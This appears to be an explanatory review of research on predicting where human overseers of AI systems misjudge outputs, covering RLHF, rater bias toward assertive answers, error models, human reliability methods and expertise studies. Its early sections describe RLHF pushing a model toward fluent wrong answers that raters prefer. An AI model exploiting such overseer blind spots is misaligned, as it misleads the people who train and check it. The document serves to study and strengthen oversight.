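# Predicting where human overseers of AI will make mistakes

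## What it means to predict an overseer's errors

People judge the output of AI systems mainly to train the systems or to decide whether a piece of their work is fit to use. Anyone who judges output for either purpose is an overseer. Some overseers' mistakes are slips that nobody could have foreseen, but others recur under the same conditions and in the same direction. Research on predicting overseers' errors tries to model those conditions well enough to say in advance which judgements will be wrong.

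An overseer who compares two answers to a factual question without looking anything up may prefer a fluent, assured answer that is wrong to a plain one that is right. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested a similar situation. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, and compared the marks with their own careful annotations. The crowdworkers marked too few errors overall, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers. If that pattern is stable, the tone of an answer alone helps a little in predicting whether a person will misjudge it.

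### Where the judgements go

Overseers who label or compare outputs to produce training data are called raters, and the best-known use of their work is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. Next, they collect raters' preferences between answers to the same prompt and fit a second model, the reward model, to those preferences. Finally, they sample answers from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model until its answers score highly.

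The reward model gives each answer a number, r. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

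The formula treats a choice the same way whether the rater chose an answer because it was better or because it sounded better. If 60% of raters pick the fluent wrong answer, its best-fitting score is higher than the other answer's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The last step of RLHF then pushes the language model towards such answers.

RLHF is now only one of the methods developers use to finish training a model. Lambert explains that they also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards where answers can be checked, and use human preferences mainly for qualities that are hard to quantify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers.

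The same document mentions a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for human review. This is the other sort of oversight, review before use. The reviewer can err by approving a wrong output (a false approval) or rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, measured both by planting errors among the judge's outputs. Experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs.

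### When a judgement counts as an error

A rater who likes short answers and a rater who likes long ones can disagree without either being mistaken. Anyone predicting errors must first define what makes a judgement wrong, which depends on the rater's job.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and a rater then errs by departing from what the designers would have said. They may provide evidence about a fact, and a rater then errs by getting the fact wrong. Or they may have a kind of authority, as representatives of the wider population, to settle how a system should behave. In this last role, an error model has nothing to predict because the raters set the standard. Much the same is true when raters serve as a poll of community opinion, because the designers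 want to measure the spread of their answers.

Even on a task with standards, an item may have more than one acceptable label. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to explain each label and then judge whether each pair of label and explanation was valid. They treated different labels with valid reasons as legitimate variation and labels given for invalid reasons as errors.

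Measuring error therefore requires a gold label, which is a verdict on the item from a method more reliable than the overseer being tested. Researchers can get one by running the code, looking up the fact, or asking someone with more expertise and time. Without gold labels they can measure only disagreement, and a rater who disagrees with four others may be the only one who checked. Gold labels can also be flawed. Hosking and colleagues annotated a subset of 300 examples for each error type themselves and acknowledged that the result was not strictly unbiased. A model fitted to such labels learns to predict where overseers will disagree with the gold labeller, which amounts to predicting error only to the extent that the gold labeller is right.

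### Random and systematic error

The standard remedy for unreliable raters is to ask several and take the majority answer. The justification goes back to a theorem Condorcet published in 1785 (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). If voters make errors independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows.

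If five independent raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time on some kind of item, the majority is right on 32% of those items, which is worse than a single rater. With 25 raters, the two figures become 98% and 15%. Adding raters reduces random error but entrenches systematic error, which recurs in the same direction on the same kind of item.

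Raters can have decent average accuracy and still be wrong more often than right on some items. If they are right 77.5% of the time on four fifths of the items and 40% of the time on the rest, their overall accuracy is 70%, as before. But as the number of raters grows, the majority's accuracy approaches only 80%, because the majority becomes right on nearly every item in the larger group and wrong on nearly every item in the smaller one. Adding raters doesn't reveal which items are in the smaller group.

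The assumption that raters err independently is also weak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people who share evidence, training or working conditions make correlated errors even if they never speak to each other. For example, five raters who read the same confidently worded paragraph share a cause of error.

Researchers also can't assume that inconsistent answers cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often answer without holding any settled preference. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators' answers had been scattered evenly around a true value, removing them would not have moved the mean that far. This doesn't prove that the annotators were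 in error, since lacking a preference is different from holding a wrong belief.

### The error model

An error model is a function that gives the probability that a given overseer misjudges a given item under given conditions:

P(error | item, overseer, conditions)

A prediction of an overseer's error can use features of the item under review, such as its subject, length and tone, as well as the overseer's knowledge and past record. It can also use the conditions of the review, such as time pressure, fatigue and the available tools.

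*Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks* (Peters, Hashemi and Rae, 2023) gives a working example of error prediction from an industrial programme in which annotators rated search results for music, video and mobile apps. The data covered 42,611 tasks from 751 annotators, with gold labels from experts who had helped to develop the guidelines. Item features included how popular a query was and whether it contained a misspelling. Annotator features were recent error rates, experience and results on a qualification test. Working conditions were represented by how far into a session the task fell. Predicting where people will misjudge a chatbot's prose is a problem of the same form.

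Two other features in that model, the time spent on the task and the label chosen, exist only after the annotator has answered. "Prediction" can mean helping a manager decide who should receive an item or picking out finished judgements for review, and a model that relies on these features can do only the second.

One shortcut is to train a model to do the task itself and suspect a human error wherever the two answers differ. Peters and colleagues point out that when the model and the annotators get the same kind of item wrong, their answers match and the error goes unnoticed. These systematic errors matter most here.

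A prediction is stronger the more of the formula it uses. The weakest kind gives only an average error rate, such as a rater misjudging 30% of items. This helps a developer decide how far to trust a batch of labels, but it doesn't show which labels are wrong. A stronger prediction identifies a kind of item that raters get wrong, such as assertive answers that contain a factual error. The developer can then rewrite the instructions or send those items to specialists. The strongest kind gives the probability of error for a single judgement, such as a 60% chance that a particular rater will misjudge a particular answer at a particular point in the shift.

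Evidence that overseers err more often on one kind of item does not show that anyone can predict which individual judgements will be wrong. Suppose raters misjudge 20% of plainly worded answers and 30% of assertive ones. That difference will do damage over a million comparisons, but the best guess about any single judgement is still that it is right, whatever the answer's tone. Even an excellent model of the raters would leave some uncertainty, since the same person may judge the same item differently on another day.

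### Scoring the predictions

Since an error model produces probabilities, one judgement cannot refute it. Statisticians score such models over many cases and on two separate qualities.

Discrimination is the ability to rank wrong judgements above right ones. The common measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk of error to a randomly chosen wrong judgement than to a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Peters and colleagues' models scored between 0.65 and 0.75, which they call moderate.

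A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among judgements to which it assigns a 30% risk of error, about 30% should turn out wrong. A model can discriminate well without being calibrated. For example, halving every probability from a calibrated model leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but makes every probability half what it should be.

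*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of heart disease risk that had almost identical AUCs, 0.771 and 0.776, in a test on two million British patients. The model with the slightly higher AUC overestimated risk, and at the traditional treatment threshold it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, against 110 for the well-calibrated model. A model of an overseer's errors with the same defect would send nearly twice as many judgements for re-checking as its threshold was meant to catch.

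Calibration also depends on the base rate, here the share of items in the stream that are faulty. In *EduPanel* about a quarter of the rating instances concerned planted errors. If every unflagged output counts as approved, the experts' detection rates imply that roughly 17% of their approvals were mistaken. Put the same experts in front of a stream with 1% faulty outputs, keep their detection rates fixed, and the figure falls to about 0.6%. An error model tuned on the first stream would badly overstate the risk in the second. (Whether detection rates do stay fixed when faults become rare is a separate question.)

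Measuring calibration takes many gold labels. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve, which here would mean 200 judgements known to be wrong and 200 known to be right. They consider calibration for every combination of predictors utopian, so a claim to know the exact risk of error in each judgement deserves suspicion.

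### The problem as alignment researchers pose it

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, and much of it relies on human answers to questions. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) asked whether those answers would be good enough. They noted that even when a question has a right answer, people may miss it because they are biased, lack domain knowledge, or don't have enough time to think it through. They added that what counts as correct may depend on the community. They asked social scientists, among other things, how to tell good judges from bad ones, whether judging ability carries over between domains, and which questions people answer better. They argued that developers who knew which questions people answer better could switch to more reliable formulations, or stop a system from pretending to answer questions that people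 cannot judge.

*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) research agenda, describes a version of this problem called "systematic human error". Raters express preferences about a model's outputs, with or without stating their confidence, and developers use those preferences to align the model. AISI assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could know in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately. It also assumes that the model knows more about the task than the raters or any AI assistants helping them. AISI's suggestions for getting good outputs from this process include weighting judgements by the rater's confidence, pooling several raters' judgements and giving raters more time. Each suggestion relies on an assumption about when raters make mistakes. For example, weighting by confidence helps only if raters are less sure when they are wrong.

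Psychologists have studied distortions of judgement for decades, but Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that researchers have rarely applied that work to the evaluation of open-ended text. Funding to do so is now available from The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million that includes AISI's agenda among the areas it wants to support.

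The assumption that the model knows more than the rater makes prediction both more useful and harder to test. Gold labels are scarce for questions that raters can't judge well, because the people who might supply the labels often can't judge them well either. Irving and Askell met the same difficulty in planning their experiments. They wanted methods for questions with no other source of truth, but could measure success only where the truth was known, so they proposed to begin with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. Researchers likewise have to start by fitting and scoring an error model on items that somebody can check, and then find out how much of its accuracy carries over to items that nobody can.

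## Types of human error and the rates assigned to them

One influential account of why people make errors began with the operators of industrial plants. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, distinguished three levels at which a trained person can work. The psychologist James Reason later based a taxonomy of errors on these levels. Both men wrote mainly about people who run machinery, but a programmer who reviews a patch written by an AI system also works partly by habit and can fail in all the ways they describe.

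### Rasmussen's three levels

At the skill-based level, a person acts smoothly, without conscious control, and usually can't explain how. Experienced programmers read familiar syntax this way. At the rule-based level, the person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule that they can normally state, such as "If the change is small and the tests pass, approve it." When no rule fits, the person has to work at the knowledge-based level, setting an explicit goal and testing possible plans against a mental model of how the system behaves. A reviewer does this when working out whether two processes could write to the same file at once.

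A single review can involve all three levels. Rasmussen adds that the boundary between the skill and rule levels depends on the person's training and attention, so two reviewers may read the same line at different levels.

People also use information differently at each level. At the rule-based level they treat a reading as a "sign" that triggers an action, while at the knowledge-based level they treat it as a "symbol" they can reason with. Rasmussen illustrates the difference with testimony to Congress from operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979. One operator had interpreted a gauge according to an emergency procedure that covered only the accidents its designers had anticipated. Another said the crew were still deciding which procedure to follow, although nobody had written one for what was happening. Similarly, a code reviewer can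 treat a passing test as a sign to approve the code, when the test shows only that the code handled the cases somebody thought to test.

### Slips and lapses

*The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (Reason, 2008) sorts errors by the person's intention. If the plan was adequate but the person didn't carry it out, the error is a slip or a lapse. If the person carried out the plan but it was inadequate, the error is a mistake.

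Slips happen during routine tasks in familiar surroundings, when the person is preoccupied or distracted, and change makes them more likely. About 40% of absent-minded slips are what Reason calls strong habit intrusions, in which a well-practised sequence of actions replaces the intended one. For example, in 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker and hit a low railway bridge, killing six people.

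Expectation distorts perception in a similar way. Train drivers occasionally see a red signal as green because it has usually been green when they reached it. A code reviewer who expects a loop to stop before the last element may read "less than or equal to" as "less than". Reason also lists conditions under which inspectors miss defects, most of which apply easily to code. Inspectors are more likely to miss a defect when something interrupts them before they reach it, when they are tired or hurried, and when they don't expect a problem there. They are also more likely to miss a defect close to one they have just found, so a reviewer who catches a wrong variable name may pass over a missing check two lines below.

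A lapse is a failure of memory. The reviewer means to check how a function handles an empty list, stops to answer a message, and comes back believing the check is done. James Reason expects omissions to be the most common error, because a person can leave out a step while planning the task, holding the plan in memory, carrying it out or checking that it was done.

In his earlier book, *Human Error* (1990), Reason rated the detection of skill-based errors as usually fairly rapid and effective. Someone who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster, for example, is likely to notice soon. Reviewers probably detect their own skill-based errors less quickly and reliably, because misreading a symbol has no visible effect and the code looks correct to them.

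### Rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes

People make rule-based mistakes when a problem looks like one they know how to handle. They may misapply a good rule, apply a bad one or fail to apply a good one. Reason's example of a misapplied good rule is a doctor who misses meningitis in a feverish child during a flu epidemic. For a code reviewer, passing tests are good evidence when somebody independent wrote them. If the AI that wrote the patch also wrote the tests, the code and the tests may share a misunderstanding, and a reviewer who relies on the tests will miss it. Taking thorough comments as proof of careful code would be a bad rule. A reviewer who skips a required check for malicious database input fails to apply a good one.

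Reason describes skill-based and rule-based errors as largely predictable because they are "strong-but-wrong", which the Josie King Foundation's *Types of Errors* defines as fitting past practice rather than current circumstances. The person repeats a response that they have often used successfully. One of the failure modes in *Human Error* is the "first exception", the first case in which a dependable rule doesn't hold. Until then, the person has had no reason to doubt the rule.

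The general explanation in Reason's later chapter is that when people lack attention, memory, knowledge or clear data, they fall back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. One can therefore predict the form of an error from what the person usually does in situations that look similar. For example, a reviewer who has approved fifty sound patches of a certain kind will tend to approve the fifty-first. Long experience strengthens such responses, which is one reason experts can fixate on a familiar solution.

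People make knowledge-based mistakes in situations that are new to them. Suppose a patch uses an encryption library the reviewer has never seen. The reviewer pieces together a partial model of how the library works, finds nothing in the patch that conflicts with it, and approves code that reuses a value that must be new each time. Reason's causes for these mistakes include limited working memory, confirmation bias, overconfidence and a habit of thinking in causal chains when the system is a network. He describes the form of these errors as variable because there are so many ways to go wrong.

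He also compares the number of errors with the number of opportunities for error. Routine work produces more errors in total than knowledge-based work, but at a much lower rate per opportunity. This makes overseers' errors harder to predict, because people are most likely to err where the form of the error is hardest to foresee. In AISI's case of a model that knows more about the task than its raters, the raters will often be doing knowledge-based work.

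People rarely catch their own mistakes of either kind, because they did what they planned to do and nothing feels wrong. According to *Human Error*, such mistakes are hard to detect and often take outside intervention to find. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason adds that they can go unnoticed for long periods and remain a matter of debate even after detection. Confidence weighting, one of AISI's suggestions, would do little about such mistakes.

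### Turning types into probabilities

Engineers who assess the risk of a nuclear plant need the probability that an operator will fail at a task, just as they need the probability that a pump will fail. The methods for estimating the probability of operator failure are called human reliability analysis. Rasmussen wrote in 1983 that the pressing need for prediction had led reliability engineers to make several premature attempts at quantification.

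One of the oldest methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), for which Swain and Guttmann prepared a handbook in 1983. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) describes its steps. The analyst breaks a task into elements, looks up a nominal error probability for each, and adjusts it for local conditions such as stress or poor equipment. The analyst then allows for dependence between elements and combines the probabilities in a tree of possible outcomes. If a task has two independent elements with error probabilities of 0.01 and 0.005, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99 × 0.995, or about 0.015.

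Dependence between reviewers' errors can matter more than their individual error rates. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults independently, 1% of faults get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of the faults that the first missed, 5% get past both.

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985, is quicker to use. The analyst matches the whole task to one of nine generic types, each with a nominal error rate, and then picks the relevant conditions from a list of 38. Each condition has a maximum effect, the largest factor by which it could multiply the nominal rate. The analyst judges what proportion of that effect is present and calculates:

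P(error) = nominal rate × product over conditions of [(maximum effect − 1) × assessed proportion + 1]

The bracket equals 1 when the proportion is 0, which leaves the rate unchanged, and equals the maximum effect when the proportion is 1. HEART assigns a nominal rate of 0.02 to routine, highly practised tasks that need little skill. Shortage of time has a maximum effect of 11. If the analyst judges the shortage to be 40% present, the bracket is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the estimate is 0.02 × 5 = 0.10. Unfamiliarity has a maximum effect of 17. If the analyst judges it to be 10% present as well, its bracket is (17 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2.6, and the estimate rises to 0.10 × 2.6 = 0.26.

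The proportions are matters of opinion. In the first calculation, a colleague who judged the time shortage to be 20% present would get 0.06, and one who judged it to be 60% present would get 0.14.

Code review fits better as a complex task that requires a high level of comprehension and skill. *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note from HPOG for the oil and gas industry, gives such tasks an error rate of 0.16. With time shortage fully present, the formula yields 1.76. A probability can't exceed 1, so analysts treat failure as certain. The formula also gives a single failure rate for the task, although a reviewer can wrongly approve code or wrongly reject it at very different rates.

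The *EduPanel* experiment shows how much freedom the analyst has. The experts there were also doing complex work, and they missed 56% of the planted errors, compared with the nominal rate of 16%. An analyst could reproduce the 56% exactly by judging time shortage to be 25% present, which multiplies the nominal rate by 3.5. But the formula gives no reason to choose 25% before seeing the result.

The evidence for the maximum effects is weaker than the precise figures suggest. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) reviewed about 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 papers that met their criteria. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, in some cases because no new evidence contradicted the original figure. They revised the other six and added two, distraction (a factor of up to 4) and time of day (a factor of 2.4 between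 the best hour, around 16:00, and the worst, around 03:00). Williams was reviewing his own method, and he and Bell acknowledge that they are less certain of the size of many effects than that the effects exist.

### How the estimates did against real performance

Kirwan and colleagues tested THERP, HEART and a faster screening technique called JHEDI in 1997. Bell and Holroyd report that all three were reasonably accurate and none outperformed the others.

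The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supported a larger test, which it described in *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014). Fourteen licensed crews worked through simulated emergencies in a full-scale replica of a reactor control system at Halden in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts used methods including HEART and versions of THERP to estimate the probability that a crew would fail at each of 15 defined actions, producing 14 sets of predictions. The staff who analysed the crews' performance did not know the predictions, and a group reviewed the predictions before learning how the crews had done.

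In the simulator, crews failed much more often when faulty instruments hid the signs of a problem. All 14 crews identified and isolated a leaking steam generator when their instruments worked normally. When the radiation indicators that would have pointed to the leak failed, 7 of the 14 did not complete this task as the study defined it. In another emergency, crews had to start a back-up form of cooling before the steam generators ran dry. All 10 crews with usable data succeeded in the simple version, but 7 of them failed when faulty level readings masked the cue to act.

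The analysts could often tell which versions of a scenario were harder, and their pooled predictions for the leak scenarios put the four hardest actions in roughly the right order. The probabilities they assigned were much less reliable. Even without the highest and lowest estimate for each action, the estimates differed by a factor of up to about 100 in the leak scenarios and about 10 in the cooling scenarios. With a hundredfold difference, one analyst might put the chance of failure at 0.5% and another at 50%. Many of the methods underestimated failure on the hardest actions, but no method was consistently too high or too low, so a manager could not correct for the bias by choosing a cautious method.

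Fourteen crews are too few to test the low estimates. If none of the 14 crews fails, the 90% interval for the true probability of failure runs from 0.0001 to 0.13, which is compatible with almost any low estimate. The evidence is stronger for the difficult actions, where several crews failed and many estimates were too low.

The NRC investigators traced some of the low predictions to analysts who paid too little attention to diagnosis. These analysts assumed that crews with detailed procedures would just follow them, but the crews had to keep interpreting the state of the plant. Other analysts described the right difficulties but didn't account for them in their probability estimates. Analysts using methods that examine how a crew might come to fail often accurately described what the crews went on to do, but their probabilities were not reliably closer to the results.

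All seven crews that missed the first deadline for back-up cooling recovered before the reactor core would have been damaged, after new information reached them. This did not fit the dependence most teams had assumed, in which missing one deadline makes a crew more likely to miss the next. A second review of a patch may likewise succeed if the reviewer has new information, such as a failed test, and will probably add less if the reviewer only rereads the same lines.

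Bell and Williams cite an earlier report from the Halden programme among the validation studies supporting HEART, and say HEART's estimates broadly correlate with known data. This is compatible with the NRC's findings, because estimates can distinguish easy tasks from hard ones without being calibrated.

### Whether analysts agree

Differences between methods explain only part of the spread in the Halden results. The NRC investigators found that teams working from the same detailed descriptions chose different influences on performance and gave them different weights. The definitions of those influences often overlapped, and most methods offered little guidance on rating them. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis*, a later commentary, also concludes that the level of analysis depended largely on the analysts' knowledge and experience. The Halden study did not measure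 how closely two teams using the same method would agree. The NRC left that to a follow-on study.

In an earlier exercise by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, fifteen teams analysing routine maintenance procedures began by dividing the work into different subtasks. Their analyses were virtually impossible to compare until the coordinators fixed the assumptions and told the teams which errors to analyse.

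Neither exercise asked analysts to sort observed errors into slips, lapses and mistakes. Analysts may find it even harder to agree on those categories, because the categories depend on what the person intended. A reviewer who approves code that crashes on an empty value may have misread the line, forgotten to check it, trusted the tests, or not known that the value could be empty. The record is the same in each case. Interviewing the reviewer helps identify a rule-based mistake, such as trusting the tests, because people can usually report their rules. But according to Rasmussen, people can't describe what guided their skilled performance.

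### The form of an error and the item it falls on

James Reason cites a children's game as evidence that errors are not random. One player asks another a series of questions whose answers are "oak", "croak", "joke", "cloak" and "smoke", then asks what the white of an egg is called. Most people answer "yolk". The questioner can predict both the wrong answer and which question will produce it.

They can do so because they know the right answer and have chosen the earlier questions to strengthen a competing wrong one. Someone predicting an overseer's errors seldom has either advantage. Reason's taxonomy supports a conditional prediction that if a patch departs from the usual pattern and the reviewer is working by habit, the reviewer will probably treat it as a usual one. Applying this prediction requires knowing whether the patch departs from the pattern, which is what the reviewer is there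 to find out.

Records of past errors can help predict where people will make mistakes. British studies of trains that passed signals at danger found that a relatively small number of signals accounted for a very large proportion of the cases, which suggested that the problem was the signals' placement and visibility. The theory of misperception explains why a driver might see green instead of red, but finding the signals where this kept happening required records of actual errors. A software team could keep similar records of the files and kinds of change in which its reviewers have missed faults.

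## How expertise changes the mistakes people make

If practice strengthens habitual responses, as James Reason argued, long experience could make some mistakes more likely while removing others. Psychologists have tested this most precisely in chess, because ratings measure each player's strength. An average rated player has about 1500 points, a candidate master 2000 to 2200 and a grandmaster more than 2500.

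### How experts see familiar patterns

A chess master can look at a board for five seconds and rebuild most of it from memory. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested this ability in a master, a good club player and a beginner. In positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly after one look, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

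Chase and Simon concluded that the chess master's short-term memory was no larger than anyone else's but held bigger units, which they called chunks. A chunk is a familiar group of pieces that long-term memory stores as a whole, so the master needs to hold only a label for it.

The result for random boards came from only three players and did not fully hold up. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) compared 13 experiments and found that the strongest group beat the weakest on random boards in 12 of them. Players recalled only about one more piece for every 400 rating points, compared with five more on real positions. A player who knows many chunks will find a few even in a random arrangement. Gobet and Simon cite similar memory experiments with electronic circuits and computer programs, so an experienced programmer's skill at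 reading code probably also depends on the code being conventional.

Chunks make experts fast as well as accurate. Earlier research by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider no more moves than weaker players do, but they consider better ones. Weaker players spend much of their time working out the consequences of bad moves. However, experts may never consider a good option that falls outside the patterns they know.

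### Experts held by a familiar solution

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, tested that risk by giving 34 chess players a position that White could win by "smothered mate", a five-move sequence known to every good player, or by a less familiar checkmate in three. They asked for the shortest win, with no time limit. Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Players who missed the three-move win then saw a version with one bishop moved, so that only the three-move win worked. Bilalić and colleagues also showed both solutions to 12 other experts and asked how many players at each level would find the shorter one.

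| Players | Found the shorter win | Other experts' forecast | Found it without the familiar solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (6) | 100% | not reported | not tested |
| International masters (6) | 50% | 86% | 100% |
| Masters (11) | 18% | 74% | 100% |
| Candidate masters (11) | 0% | 59% | 100% |

Everyone who failed found the same solution once the familiar one was removed, so ignorance can't explain the failures. Neither can lack of effort, because they searched for about as long as the players who succeeded, between 7 and 10 seconds. The familiar solution lowered the experts' performance to roughly the level of players three standard deviations weaker who saw the problem without it. In chess, a gap that size normally means the weaker player has almost no chance of winning.

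Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, describe tracking the eyes of candidate masters as they worked on the same problem. The players said, and sincerely believed, that they were looking for a shorter win, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate. The effect persisted after the smothered mate was removed from the problem. Players who had already seen it took 78 seconds to solve the new version, while comparable players who started with that version took 37. A code reviewer who takes a second look at a patch may likewise spend it on the lines that support their first impression.

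Bilalić and colleagues also used the results to fit a simple model that predicts errors from the player's rating alone. Each drop of 100 points divided the odds of finding the shorter win by 3.67. The fitted probability of success was 64% for an average grandmaster, 12% for a master rated 2350 and 1% for a candidate master. The model fits grandmasters less well, since all six succeeded, and it doesn't carry over to other positions. In a second experiment with four new problems, the same drop in rating divided the odds by only 1.82.

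The 12 forecasters did worse than the model. They knew the game and their fellow players, and they ranked the three groups correctly, but they greatly overestimated how many would succeed. On the new problems, they expected 73% of candidate masters to find the best move, but only 35% did. The forecasters had just seen the answers, which may have made the problems look easier. Analysts in the Halden reactor study had the same trouble predicting absolute levels.

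The familiar solution in these problems was good, so players had little reason to doubt it. When the familiar move was a blunder in a later eye-tracking experiment, every expert avoided it. For an overseer, the closest equivalent to these problems is therefore an AI answer that is adequate on most counts and wrong on one, rather than one that is plainly bad.

### Radiologists and the gorilla

Experts can also miss something because they are looking for something else. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) failed to report it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

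The instruction to look for nodules is a more likely reason for missing the gorilla than expertise, which is sometimes blamed. None of the 25 novices who did the same task noticed the gorilla, and they found only 12% of the nodules, while the radiologists found 55%. An overseer told to check a patch for security holes may similarly miss a line that deletes a customer's records.

### When intuition deserves trust

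Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and nurses whose intuitions were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's quick judgement. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have been able to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

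Reviewing AI output meets these conditions only in some tasks. A programmer who runs a patch learns within minutes whether it crashes, but may not learn for years, if ever, that it let an attacker in. So the same programmer can have sound intuitions about crashes and poor ones about security. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise.

Raters who compare chatbot answers usually have less chance to learn from their mistakes, because nobody tells them later which answer was true. A manager may tell them how often they agree with other raters, but this teaches them to predict what the other raters will choose. Even plentiful feedback can mislead, as in a story Kahneman and Klein retell about a doctor who was known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was spreading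 the disease.

The environment is not very regular either. Developers replace their models often, and a sign that indicated errors in one model's output may not indicate them in the next model's.

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested whether labelled examples would help people make an unfamiliar judgement. Seven computer science graduate students read harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs, and the reasoning a language model had written before answering. They then predicted whether the final answer would be safe (typically a refusal) or unsafe. Some students received 100 labelled examples to study first.

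On 60 test items, the students with examples did slightly worse, with an average F1 of 0.52 against 0.57 for the others. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and here it falls when a person misses safe answers or calls unsafe ones safe. Scores within the second group varied by 0.11 around the average, so a gap of 0.05 between two groups this small suggests that the examples gave little help, but is no evidence that they did harm. Accuracy was 76% with examples and 78% without. In some of Chan and colleagues' datasets, up to 75% of answers were unsafe. With data that lopsided, a person could be nearly as accurate by answering "unsafe" every time.

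The students' comments suggest why they learned so little. Some relied on the length of the reasoning or on words like "illegal", which had no consistent connection with the outcome, because a model could write that a request was illegal and then fulfil it. One studied the examples for more than an hour without finding a usable strategy, while another thought them intuitive enough not to need a second look. Yet a simple statistical classifier, trained on the same 100 examples but reading the model's internal activations instead of its text, beat both groups. There was a regularity to learn, but the people had no access to the place where it was clearest. (An hour or so with 100 examples is also far from the long practice that Kahneman and Klein had in mind.)

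### What novices know about their own competence

AISI's proposal to weight judgements by confidence assumes that people have some idea when they are wrong. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that the least competent people are the least aware of their mistakes. They tested students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how they compared with their peers. Students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd, while the best students underestimated their standing. Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that people need the same knowledge to recognise a right answer as to produce one. In support, they found that a short course in logic made weak students better at judging how they had done.

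The main objection is statistical. Suppose that all students guess that they are at the 62nd percentile. Those in the bottom quarter are on average at about the 12th, so they overestimate themselves by 50 points. Those in the top quarter are at about the 88th, so they underestimate themselves by 26. The result looks like Kruger and Dunning's, although all the students in the example have equal self-knowledge. Whenever two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that this regression, together with most people's belief that they are above average, accounts for the pattern.

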